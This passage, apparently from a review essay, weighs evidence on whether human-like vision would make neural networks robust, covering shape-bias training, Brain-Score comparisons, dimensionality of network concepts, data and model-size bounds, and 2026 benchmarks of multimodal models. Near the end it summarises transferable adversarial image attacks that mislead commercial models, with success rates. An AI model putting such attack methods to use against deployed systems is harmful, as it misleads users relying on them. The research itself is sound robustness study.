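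Cai and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the resulting shape bias as human-like. The scores ranged from 19% to 45%, and one of the four types of network barely differed from its standard counterpart. The scores aren't comparable with the 0.90 in Lu's study because Cai and colleagues divide by a different total, which includes pictures that only a rival network classified by shape or texture. On plain silhouettes, the ResNet scored 41%, compared with 54% after standard training. None of the ten benchmarks involves an attacker, so the study supports the premise only for natural change.

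### Teaching a network which parts matter

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, copy something more specific, namely which parts of a picture people use to recognise an object. They took maps that people had made for almost 200,000 ImageNet pictures, marking for example the face of a monkey or the wheels of a car. A training method called the neural harmonizer then rewards a network for relying on the same places. Leaving out some technical terms, it minimises

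label loss + λ Σᵢ ‖Pᵢ(m) − Pᵢ(φ)‖,

where m is a map of the pixels that most affect the network's answer, φ is the human map, Pᵢ shrinks both maps to one of several sizes, and λ sets how much the human map counts.

Linsley and colleagues argue that where an attack changes the image matters, as well as how small a successful attack can be. If an attacker has to distort the monkey's face to fool the network, people will notice the change or find the monkey harder to recognise. An attack that also makes the image harder for people to recognise is hardly an adversarial example. The researchers therefore also measured how well successful attacks lined up with the human maps.

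Progress on ImageNet has made networks somewhat harder to fool but less human-like. Across 283 networks, the more accurate ones needed larger alterations to fool them (a correlation of 0.70), but those alterations were less likely to fall on the parts of a picture that people use (−0.53). Attacks on the most accurate network, which was right on 89.6% of ImageNet pictures, tended to avoid the parts that people marked.

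The harmonizer improved both. A harmonized ResNet-50 withstood alterations about 60% as large as an adversarially trained one could, and was 14% more accurate on ordinary pictures. Attacks on it concentrated on the features people use, such as the monkey's face.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. The attack took only three steps, and a longer search might have found smaller alterations that worked. The harmonizer also trains the network's gradients directly, and this kind of attack follows those gradients, so it is not surprising that the alterations concentrate on the monkey's face, where training has pointed the gradient. An attack that doesn't use gradients would better test whether other weak spots remain.

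A dispute over Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifier shows how hard it is to settle such doubts. Other researchers reported attacks that broke it, but according to a note published in 2025, errors in their implementation had let the alterations exceed the budget. Some attacks still worked within the budget.

### Comparisons across many models

A single method can succeed for reasons unrelated to being human-like. VOneNet, for instance, contains noise, which is also a common engineering technique. Comparing many networks, built by many people for many purposes, is a better test of whether human-likeness itself is associated with robustness.

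Hoak, Li and McDaniel made such a comparison with Brain-Score, a public collection of tests of how closely networks resemble biological vision. They used 144 networks and 105 benchmarks of three kinds. Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal signals with recordings from the visual cortex. Behavioural ones compare its answers and mistakes with people's. Engineering ones simply measure performance, for example on corrupted or unusual pictures. The researchers averaged each network's scores within each kind, attacked it with AutoAttack, and calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average could explain:

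| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural resemblance | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural resemblance | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering performance | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At the smallest budget, general resemblance to human vision weakly predicts robustness, and plain performance predicts it better. At 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, none of the three measures has a statistically significant link with robustness. In an earlier version of the study, with 118 networks and 106 benchmarks, Hoak and colleagues found slightly stronger links, of up to 13% for neural resemblance and 7.1% for behavioural resemblance, so the evidence for the premise weakened when they added networks.

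Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the larger budgets, the best neural predictor was how closely a network matched the responses to natural textures in V2, the area that follows V1. Measures of shape bias also stayed positively linked with robustness. Some networks, like people, do badly when an object's outline is broken up or distorted, and at small budgets these tended to be more robust than networks that could manage without the outline. But some benchmarks of every kind were linked with lower robustness, including many of the behavioural ones at the two larger budgets.

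Texture and shape can both matter because the texture benchmarks test whether a network responds to texture as the brain does, not whether it classifies by texture. Harrington and Deza suggest why responding this way might help. Away from the centre of gaze, people seem to keep a summary of the texture in each region and lose the exact arrangement of its details. In their tests of side vision, people judged images built from an adversarially trained network much as they judged images from a standard model of this summarising. A system that keeps only the summary would lose many of the faint details that an attacker relies on.

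There are two reasons for caution about the individual benchmarks. First, Hoak and colleagues calculated 315 correlations, one for each of 105 benchmarks at three budgets, and about 16 of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Second, the collection included adversarially trained networks. In a map of all the benchmark scores, the robust networks formed one tight cluster, while the vulnerable ones were scattered. Hoak and colleagues take this as a sign that a particular kind of resemblance leads to robustness. It could equally mean that adversarial training changes networks in a characteristic way, making them robust and, separately, a little more sensitive to shape. Researchers would have to raise shape bias by other means and then attack the resulting networks to tell these explanations apart, as Lu and colleagues did at a very small budget.

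### Images on which robust models disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues asked the converse question of whether robust networks classify images as people do. They chose four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which keep between 42% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. People and these networks both usually classify ordinary photographs correctly, so such photographs would not distinguish them well. The researchers instead looked for pictures on which the networks would disagree with each other.

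For each pair of networks, they picked two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched for a picture that the first network confidently called a lion and the second confidently called a race car. An image generator drew the candidates, which kept the pictures looking like objects of some kind instead of noise. The search adjusted the generator's settings to make

log p₁(lion) + log p₂(race car)

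as large as possible, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give. This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then classified them, with ten people judging each picture and choosing between the same two labels.

Each network matched an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other people who saw the picture matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, the networks did no better than guessing.

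The design guarantees part of this result, so it doesn't by itself show that robust networks capture nothing about how people see. On every picture, one network's label is "lion" and the other's is "race car", so a person who chooses either label agrees with exactly one network. The two networks' scores must therefore add up to 100%, and the average over all four networks must be 50%, however human-like they are. The search also works like an attack, looking for the rare pictures on which at least one network must disagree with people, so the result reveals little about how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

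The design does allow a network to score well above or below 50%, however. If one of the four had seen the way people do, it would have matched people's judgements in nearly all its disagreements with the others and scored about 86%, while the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating participants who classified as one of the networks did, and that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The study therefore found that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

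Seventeen other robust networks, which had played no part in making the pictures, gave a fairer estimate of the gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2%, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Selection may still have lowered the networks' scores somewhat, because the 17 had learned from similar data by similar methods and could share some of the weak spots of the four networks used to make the pictures, whereas nobody had searched for pictures that divide people. The gap of 14 percentage points is therefore probably larger than it would be on ordinary photographs, but robust networks clearly differ from people more than people differ from one another.

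The 17 networks' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 39% to 61%, and Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between resistance to attack and agreement with people, though with so few networks they could have missed a modest one. They also describe an earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues, in which people tended to agree with the robust network when robust and ordinary networks disagreed about a picture. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network somewhat closer to human vision at first, with little further gain as robustness increases.

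Reznik and colleagues explain why it might stop there. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only in a small neighbourhood around each training photograph. It doesn't directly constrain answers for pictures further away, where people still agree on what they see, so two equally robust networks can have quite different decision boundaries there.

This result shows that engineers can reach today's level of robustness without human-like vision, and that a good score on the leaderboard is no evidence that a network sees as people do. It doesn't refute the second premise, which says that human-like vision brings robustness, not that robustness requires it.

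Reznik and colleagues suggest building classifiers out of image generators. An ordinary classifier learns only to tell classes apart, whereas a generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a given picture. It therefore learns something about the whole space of pictures, not only the borders between labels. They cite work in which such classifiers, built from text-to-image models, had a human-like shape bias, made mistakes much like people's and came close to human accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture. This is strong evidence of robustness to natural change, but whether these classifiers would also agree with people on pictures designed to make humans and machines disagree is still untested at the scale of ImageNet.

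## Why fully general vision may be out of reach

The third premise is that people can build a machine that sees as humans do. Human brains already see this way, so nobody can expect to prove that such a machine is physically impossible. The serious doubts are about the method, because there are several reasons to think that training networks on large collections of pictures won't produce a system that copes with unanticipated changes.

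### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that networks accept vastly more images as a cat than people do. They define a network's concept of a cat as the set of all images that it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. Nobody can list that set, so they collect samples from it:

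1. Start from pure noise, with every value in the picture drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. Change the values slightly in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in "cat".
3. Move any value that has left the range back to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the confidence passes 90%.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. Their main measure, the participation ratio, starts from the directions in which the samples vary and the variance λ along each one:

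(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

The ratio would be 10 if the samples varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The ratio was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of one class.

As a check, they compared each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 3.5% further away than the first, and in 500 dimensions only 0.14%. This method gave about 20 dimensions for photographs and at least 500 for the network. The figure for the network is a minimum because the method underestimates large numbers of dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples.

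The gap is even wider for larger pictures. The concepts of an ordinary ImageNet network filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while photographs fill only about 20. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that there are exponentially many images that a network confidently calls a cat and a person would not. Most of the images they sampled look like noise.

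This would explain why attacks are so easy. If the network's "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. To show how distance depends on dimension, they use a simplified model in which a concept is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

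(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average, after squaring. The ellipsoid extends in d directions, so only the other D − d contribute to the first term. The second term matters only if the ellipsoid is too short to reach the image in the directions it does cover.

In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for an ellipsoid that used every dimension. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still four times the largest distance the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget allows. The simplified model therefore shows why a high-dimensional concept is closer to everything, but not why it is close enough for a standard attack to reach.

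Salvatore and colleagues then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from the RobustBench leaderboard. The more robust networks had concepts with fewer dimensions, and the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach them. But even in the most robust networks, the concepts had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. In one network that withstood 71% of attacks, the concepts with the fewest dimensions were horse, dog and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Some samples from these concepts were recognisable as the right animal.

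### Whether the comparison with people is fair

Salvatore and colleagues sample the network's concept by searching from noise, but use photographs to represent the human concept. People also recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures. The full set of images that people accept as a cat has all 3,072 dimensions, because slightly changing any value in a photograph doesn't hide the cat. The human and network sets can differ only in how far they extend in each direction.

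The Tübingen noise experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice of pictures matters. Its pictures had 50,176 grey values and 30% contrast. If the photographs alone had a participation ratio of 20 and their brightness had a standard deviation of 0.25 at full contrast, adding noise at w = 0.1, which people mostly coped with, would raise the ratio to about 50. Noise at w = 0.35, where people were wrong more than half of the time, would raise it to about 1,300. People were surely less than 90% confident about many of those noisier pictures, so 1,300 isn't an exact counterpart to the network's figure. Including noisy pictures can clearly raise the human figure many times over, but 1,300 is still under 3% of the available dimensions, compared with over 86% for the ImageNet network.

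The search procedure also partly determines the result. Pure noise varies equally in every direction. If a network becomes confident after only a small change to the noise, the finished samples are still mostly noise and still vary in nearly every direction. High dimension and a short distance from noise are then nearly the same fact, so it's not surprising that they go together.

Another problem is that the 90% threshold is stricter for some networks than for others. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary ones are often at least 95% confident. The threshold may therefore account for some of the fall in dimension among robust networks. The test on CLIP is stricter still, requiring a similarity of 0.6 between picture and text. Ordinary pictures reach only about 0.3 for a simple description such as "an image of a cat", so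 the resulting set leaves out most photographs of cats. Replacing the description with random letters gave about as many dimensions, which suggests that the experiment measures how easily a search can push noise towards any text.

These objections don't change the main observation that networks confidently label a huge range of images that mean nothing to people. This shows how far networks are from fully general vision, but it doesn't prove that they can't reach it. Adversarial training has already lowered the ratio from about 3,060 to about 250, although nobody designed it to do so.

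### The extra data that robustness needs

A network might fail to become robust just because it has too few training examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar et al., 2018) proves that this can happen even in a very simple problem.

Two classes of points lie in a space of d dimensions. One class is centred on a point θ, whose coordinates are each about 1 in size, and the other on −θ. Every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of around d^¼. Telling the classes apart reliably requires combining many coordinates, because each one helps only a little. A learner can use one labelled example as an estimate of θ and classify 99% of new points correctly by checking which side they fall on.

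Now let an attacker shift every coordinate by up to ε. The correct class contributes about d to the learner's score. The attacker shifts each coordinate against the learner's estimate of θ, and most of that estimate is noise. After averaging n examples, the noise in each coordinate of the estimate is about d^¼/√n, so the attacker can remove about

ε × d × d^¼/√n

from the score. This is less than d only if n is greater than ε²√d. For a fixed ε, the learner therefore needs about √d times as much data to be robust as to be accurate. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 388 for an ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide.

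Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better on this problem. The proof uses a single fixed shift for each class, so the limit applies even if the attacker can't adapt to the trained classifier. An unlucky change in conditions could have the same effect, so the limit is relevant to generalisation more broadly.

Real networks show a similar pattern. Schmidt and colleagues trained one on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures until it fitted them almost perfectly, but it classified only 47% of attacked test pictures correctly. It got about 87% of unaltered test pictures right, so its ability to classify carried over to new pictures much better than its resistance to attack.

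However, the same paper shows that knowledge about the data can replace extra examples. In another simple problem, every coordinate is either −1 or +1, and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. A learner that only adds up weighted coordinates again needs many more examples to become robust. But if it first rounds every value to −1 or +1, it removes the attacker's small shifts and needs no extra data. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step made a network for reading them almost as robust as the best at the time. No one has found such a simple structure in photographs of cats. Copying human vision is a bet that these photographs have some more complicated structure, and that the brain uses it.

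### The model size that robustness needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a limit on model size. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a small constant is hard to fool with small alterations. Suppose that a model with p adjustable weights fits n training examples with d values each, and fits them so closely that it has memorised some of the noise in their labels. Leaving out factors that depend on the noise, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

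√(nd/p).

A model with as many weights as training examples can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant is at least about √d, where d is the dimension of the input. To keep the constant small, the model needs about d times as many weights as examples.

Bubeck and Sellke apply this to ImageNet in what they call a "highly speculative" calculation. ImageNet has about 14 million images with about 200,000 values each. The values in a photograph depend heavily on one another, so Bubeck and Sellke guess that the effective dimension is around a hundred times smaller. By this estimate, a robust network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ weights, while the networks then being trained for robustness had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggest that ImageNet models may lack robustness simply because they are too small.

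If so, the obstacle is cost, since companies already train language models of that size. But the theorem gives only a minimum size, and a network that meets it could still be easy to fool. The minimum also depends on a condition called isoperimetry, under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this condition and finds a weaker limit of √(n/p), so in general a model may need only about as many weights as examples. Theorists are still working out how widely each version applies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) credits Das and colleagues with extending the original law to the kinds of loss used to train classifiers.

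### Many solutions with the same test score

Even with enough data and a large enough network, training may produce the wrong solution. In the cow example, the pictures contain a shortcut that improves the test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, where many settings of the weights can give the same score. One of them might work everywhere, but nothing in the training process favours it.

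Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training pictures. On ordinary test pictures, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, and accuracy on one kind of damage did not reliably predict accuracy on another.

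Two copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary test pictures in the classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a set of pictures of objects in unusual positions. They disagreed on 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures.

More training data reduced this disagreement but did not end it. The same researchers tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The copies differed only in the last stage of training. They disagreed on 9.4% of the ordinary pictures and 25.3% of the ObjectNet ones, and their scores on low-contrast pictures varied about 20 times as much as their scores on ordinary pictures.

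This matters because an engineer could test two networks, find them equally good and install the one that will fail. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of this problem in ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data than on pictures from familiar types.

The random seed explains only a small part of the failure, though. Pixelation lowered average accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7%, so a copy one standard deviation above average still got almost 80% of the pictures wrong. If training could end at any solution that fit the data, one of the 50 copies might have been much more robust, but they all did badly in slightly different ways. This suggests that current training methods are consistently biased towards solutions that don't generalise well. Such a bias is a worse problem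 than bad luck, though it may be easier to study.

D'Amour and colleagues are fairly optimistic that engineers can steer training towards better solutions without losing ordinary accuracy. They also recommend stress tests, which check a network under specific conditions before anyone relies on it. However, these tests can only rule out failures that somebody has thought of.

People grow up with different experiences but see in much the same way. In Reznik's study of pictures chosen to make robust networks give different answers, people usually agreed with one another. Something about the brain or how it learns must narrow down the possible solutions, and engineers don't yet know what it is.

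### Training data that already cover the test

CLIP's success with drawings and odd photographs seems to come from its web training data. It may have learned to generalise from that data, or the data may just have included similar pictures. Two studies led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan tried to distinguish between these explanations.

In the earlier study, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed near copies from a training set of about 200 million captioned web images plus the ImageNet training pictures. For every sketch in a standard test, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and deleted any web image that was even more similar to the sketch, which removed 8.3 million images. A new CLIP model trained on the rest was right on 44.8% of the sketches, down from 50.2%. A typical ImageNet model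 with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would get only about 14%, so near copies explain little of CLIP's advantage.

But this filter could remove a sketch of a dog and leave millions of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that about 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions had survived in a version of the training set filtered against six tests at once. They went further and tried to remove renditions altogether. They labelled thousands of web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, used these to train a program to sort the rest, and kept only the images it was very sure about. This left 57 million natural images. They trained one CLIP model on these and another on a random 57 million web images, then tested both on sets from which they had removed pictures of the wrong kind:

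| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding photographs did not close the gap. The researchers conclude that training on web data creates only an "illusion" of generalisation to new kinds of picture.

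That is a little too strong, since 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Models that had seen more photographs also needed fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy on drawings, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over. Only about 8% to 14% of the random web images were clearly renditions, which suggests that a modest number of examples is enough to cover a new style. This is encouraging for engineers who can list the conditions they expect, but less so for anyone who wants a system that works without such a list.

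Networks can also learn to cope with one change without learning the general idea behind it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on pictures partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. The network then coped with patterns of new shapes and at new angles, but not in new colours.

The best reply comes from the deliberately strange distortions in LAION-C, which are rare or absent on the web. Li and colleagues compared 58 vision models with 19 people who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best model matched or beat the best person on most of the six distortions, and was far ahead on three. Familiarity with the distortions can't easily explain these results. But the models made different mistakes from people, and probably relied partly on background pixels. So large models can generalise to some conditions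 that their training data lack, but they don't seem to do it the way people do. Six distortions are also a small sample of what could happen to a picture.

### How much data the trend would require

If current methods keep improving as training sets grow, it may not matter that they have no guarantee of success. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after somebody alters them. It followed the line

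attack success = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images),

in per cent. For the 1.28 million images in the usual ImageNet training set, this gives about 36%. For 22 billion, it gives about 23%. Each tenfold increase in data removes only about three percentage points, so reaching 5% would take about 10¹⁶ images, or roughly 450,000 times the largest training set in the study. At 30 images a second, a person would need about ten million years to see that many.

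The "attacks" in this study were colour changes, geometric patterns, pasted objects, ordinary corruptions and changes of style. None of them used a network's gradients to search for its weak points, so by the definitions used here, the trend is mostly about natural change. It doesn't show how well web data would protect a network against a determined attacker. Adversarial training does address such attacks, but by one projection it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match people on CIFAR-10.

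The figure of 10¹⁶ images is also much less solid than it looks. Models trained on more data are usually larger as well, and the two were clearly correlated in this study (0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues separated them, they found

attack success = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(weights).

On this account, nearly all the improvement comes from model size. The two formulas fit the same 36 models but give wildly different forecasts for reaching 5%:

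| What grows | What 5% would take |
|---|---|
| Data, with model size growing alongside as usual | about 10¹⁶ images |
| Data only, for a model with 1.14 billion weights | about 10⁴² images |
| Model size only, with 22 billion images | about 16 billion weights |

The first two are unattainable, but the third is quite feasible. None of them is very reliable, because each extends a straight line well beyond the models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested. The pessimistic forecast about data therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that collecting more images of the same kind is a poor way to make a network robust.

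Better-chosen images seem to help far more. The best model in the study, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. The trend predicts a rate of about 30% for that many images, and about 200 trillion images would be needed to reach 10.3%. DINOv2-G was also one of the larger models, but the formula that includes model size still predicts about 20%.

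### People learn from less

The main reply to all these arguments is that children learn to see. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, 2022) compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 with adults and with neural networks. Children of four to six were already remarkably good at recognising distorted pictures, and better than networks trained on ImageNet. Huber also estimated how many images the children had seen in their lives, and concluded that they needed relatively little data to become so robust. They can hardly have practised on most of the distortions, so practice is unlikely to explain their robustness.

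How much visual data a child receives depends on what counts as an image. At Yuille and Liu's rate of 30 images a second, a five-year-old has seen a few billion, more than most of the networks in Zimmerli's study were trained on. But nearly all of those images are almost identical to the one before. A child has seen far fewer different objects and scenes than a web collection contains, and hardly any of them were labelled.

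Children therefore show that the trend with data doesn't hold for every learner, and that something can single out a robust solution from the many that fit the same experience. They are weaker evidence against the theorems about attacks. Under Schmidt's result, a learner can make up for missing examples with knowledge of the data's structure, and a child may be born with some of that knowledge, which evolved over a much longer time. Children's good performance on distorted pictures also doesn't show how well their vision would withstand an optimal attack.

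It is also unclear whether engineers need to discover anything new to match a child. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) estimated that methods that learn without labels would typically need between a million and a billion years of visual experience to match people on ImageNet, and even longer to match them on tests of robustness. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) put the figure for ordinary ImageNet accuracy at 20,000 hours of video, or 2.3 years. That is four times as much video as any model in its experiment had seen, and the estimate also assumes sharper pictures and a model with 2.5 billion weights, about four times as many as the largest one tested.

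That is a short extrapolation compared with 450,000 times as many images, so it deserves more trust than the trend with data. But it leaves out robustness, where Orhan found machines even further behind. The change from a million years to 2.3 also shows that such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of method and model size, so claims that general vision is either close or decades away should be made cautiously.

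## How close machine vision has come to human vision

To judge claims about how close machine vision is to human vision, researchers compare the accuracy of people and machines, or how many pictures each gets right. They also compare mistakes, because two systems with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures.

### Distorted pictures in 2021

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports both comparisons for 52 models and 90 people. The researchers used 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and photographs with noise, blur or weak contrast. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, as in the Tübingen experiments of 2018. This time several people saw the same pictures, so the researchers could compare answers picture by picture. They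 collected 85,120 answers.

Standard networks trained on about a million ImageNet photographs generally did worse than people. Networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images came much closer, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million was more accurate than people on average across the 17 test sets. More data helped more than better design. Stronger adversarial training, which trains a network against attacks, made networks cope worse with random damage to the images. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%.

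The best models still did about as well as people in 2025, when Li and colleagues gave people more time to look (2.5 seconds per picture) and used stranger distortions. Machines began to overtake people about five years ago in average accuracy at naming everyday objects in damaged photographs.

### General models in late 2026

Much of the best machine vision now comes from general models, which take in pictures and text together and usually answer in words. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six of them in September 2026 on 55 benchmarks, which they grouped into 34 capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of the six on every capability in this table, where scores are out of 100:

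| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Two-dimensional spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Three-dimensional and multi-view reasoning | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Telling fine details apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
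| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

A gap of ten or twenty points can mean a large difference in reliability. Astra makes almost three times as many mistakes as people in counting and about 21 times as many in visual recognition.

The score for visual recognition is hard to interpret, however. Rasheed and colleagues list their benchmarks but don't specify which ones make up this category. It probably includes searching for details in a picture as well as naming what it shows, because one of the earlier systems they compare with Astra in this category is SEAL, which came out together with V\*Bench, a test of visual search. The human scores come from the benchmarks' own reports, where these exist, so the 98.9 may cover only some of the tests behind the 77.0.

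Models also do poorly when an answer has to be exact. Astra's three-dimensional reconstructions had about 2.3 times the error of a specialised program. When Astra and an image generator brightened a dark photograph of a bowling alley, they turned four pins into five. Astra counted better, however, when it used tools and marked each object first, which added no more than about 20% to the cost.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) makes the gap look far wider. It has 17 tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 questions, or 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Fable 5 looked fairly close to people in Rasheed's study, where it scored 69.6 on counting, so the size of the gap can depend on who wrote the questions. The exam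 has only five questions per task. It dates from July, two months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so 10.6% may no longer be the best score.

Neither study tests whether a model still recognises things when a picture is damaged or when somebody has altered it to deceive the model.

### Frontier models on distorted and attacked pictures

General models now cope well with random noise. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports ten models' scores on questions about spatial and physical reasoning, first with clean pictures and then with increasing noise. With the strongest noise, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 64.1% to 64.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 50.8% to 49.8%. Claude Opus 5's score fell the most, from 62.4% to 56.2%.

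If the study measures noise in the usual 255 brightness steps, its strongest noise is about as large, relative to a picture's contrast, as the noise that halved VGG-16's accuracy in the Tübingen experiment. That would be a large improvement in under ten years. But the tasks are different, and a model that partly guesses from the wording of a question loses little accuracy when noise covers the picture.

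Gemini 3 Flash became worse at operating household devices from pictures as the pictures became blurrier. In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), it succeeded 55.0% of the time with sharp pictures, 51.9% with slight blur and 38.5% with strong blur. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, because the task requires reading labels and finding small buttons, which blur makes harder for people too.

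*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranks the distortions that most harm the performance of openly available models. Zoom blur, the streaking that appears when a camera zooms during an exposure, lowered one model's score by 12.3 points at the highest setting. The ranking also shows that a distortion's nominal strength is a poor guide to its effect. Glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 12B by 8.9 points at the low setting but only 4.6 at the medium one.

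Attacks succeed far more often than these losses would suggest. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a way to alter pictures so that commercial models mistake them for other pictures chosen in advance. The paper tests the attack with 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method. The companies keep these models' weights secret, and an attacker who had them would probably succeed even more often.

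The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results under a much stricter rule, which requires a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1 between the model's response and the target. Under that rule, its attack succeeded between 3.3% and 15.0% of the time on slightly older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. An attack that fails this test might still have fooled the model, for example if the model describes the wrong animal but misses the background of the target picture.

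Longer reasoning gave no clear protection. The strict success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was 12.1% in its standard mode and 15.0% in its thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 3.8% and 3.3% respectively. If a model's first stage has already turned a picture of a dog into signals that mean "ship", later reasoning may not correct the error.

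### Whether machines make the same mistakes as people

Suppose that a person and a model are each right about 80% of the pictures in a test. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the pictures. Researchers correct for this with a measure called error consistency,

κ = (o − e)/(1 − e),

where o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Unrelated mistakes give 0, and failing on exactly the same pictures gives 1. At 80% accuracy, a value of 0.4 means that about half of the model's mistakes are on pictures that the person also got wrong. By chance it would be a fifth.

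In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that most models, even very different ones, tended to fail on the same pictures as each other but on different pictures from people. Larger training sets narrowed this gap for some kinds of distortion but not for others. On the newer distortions in LAION-C, Li and colleagues found that agreement between the errors of people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4.

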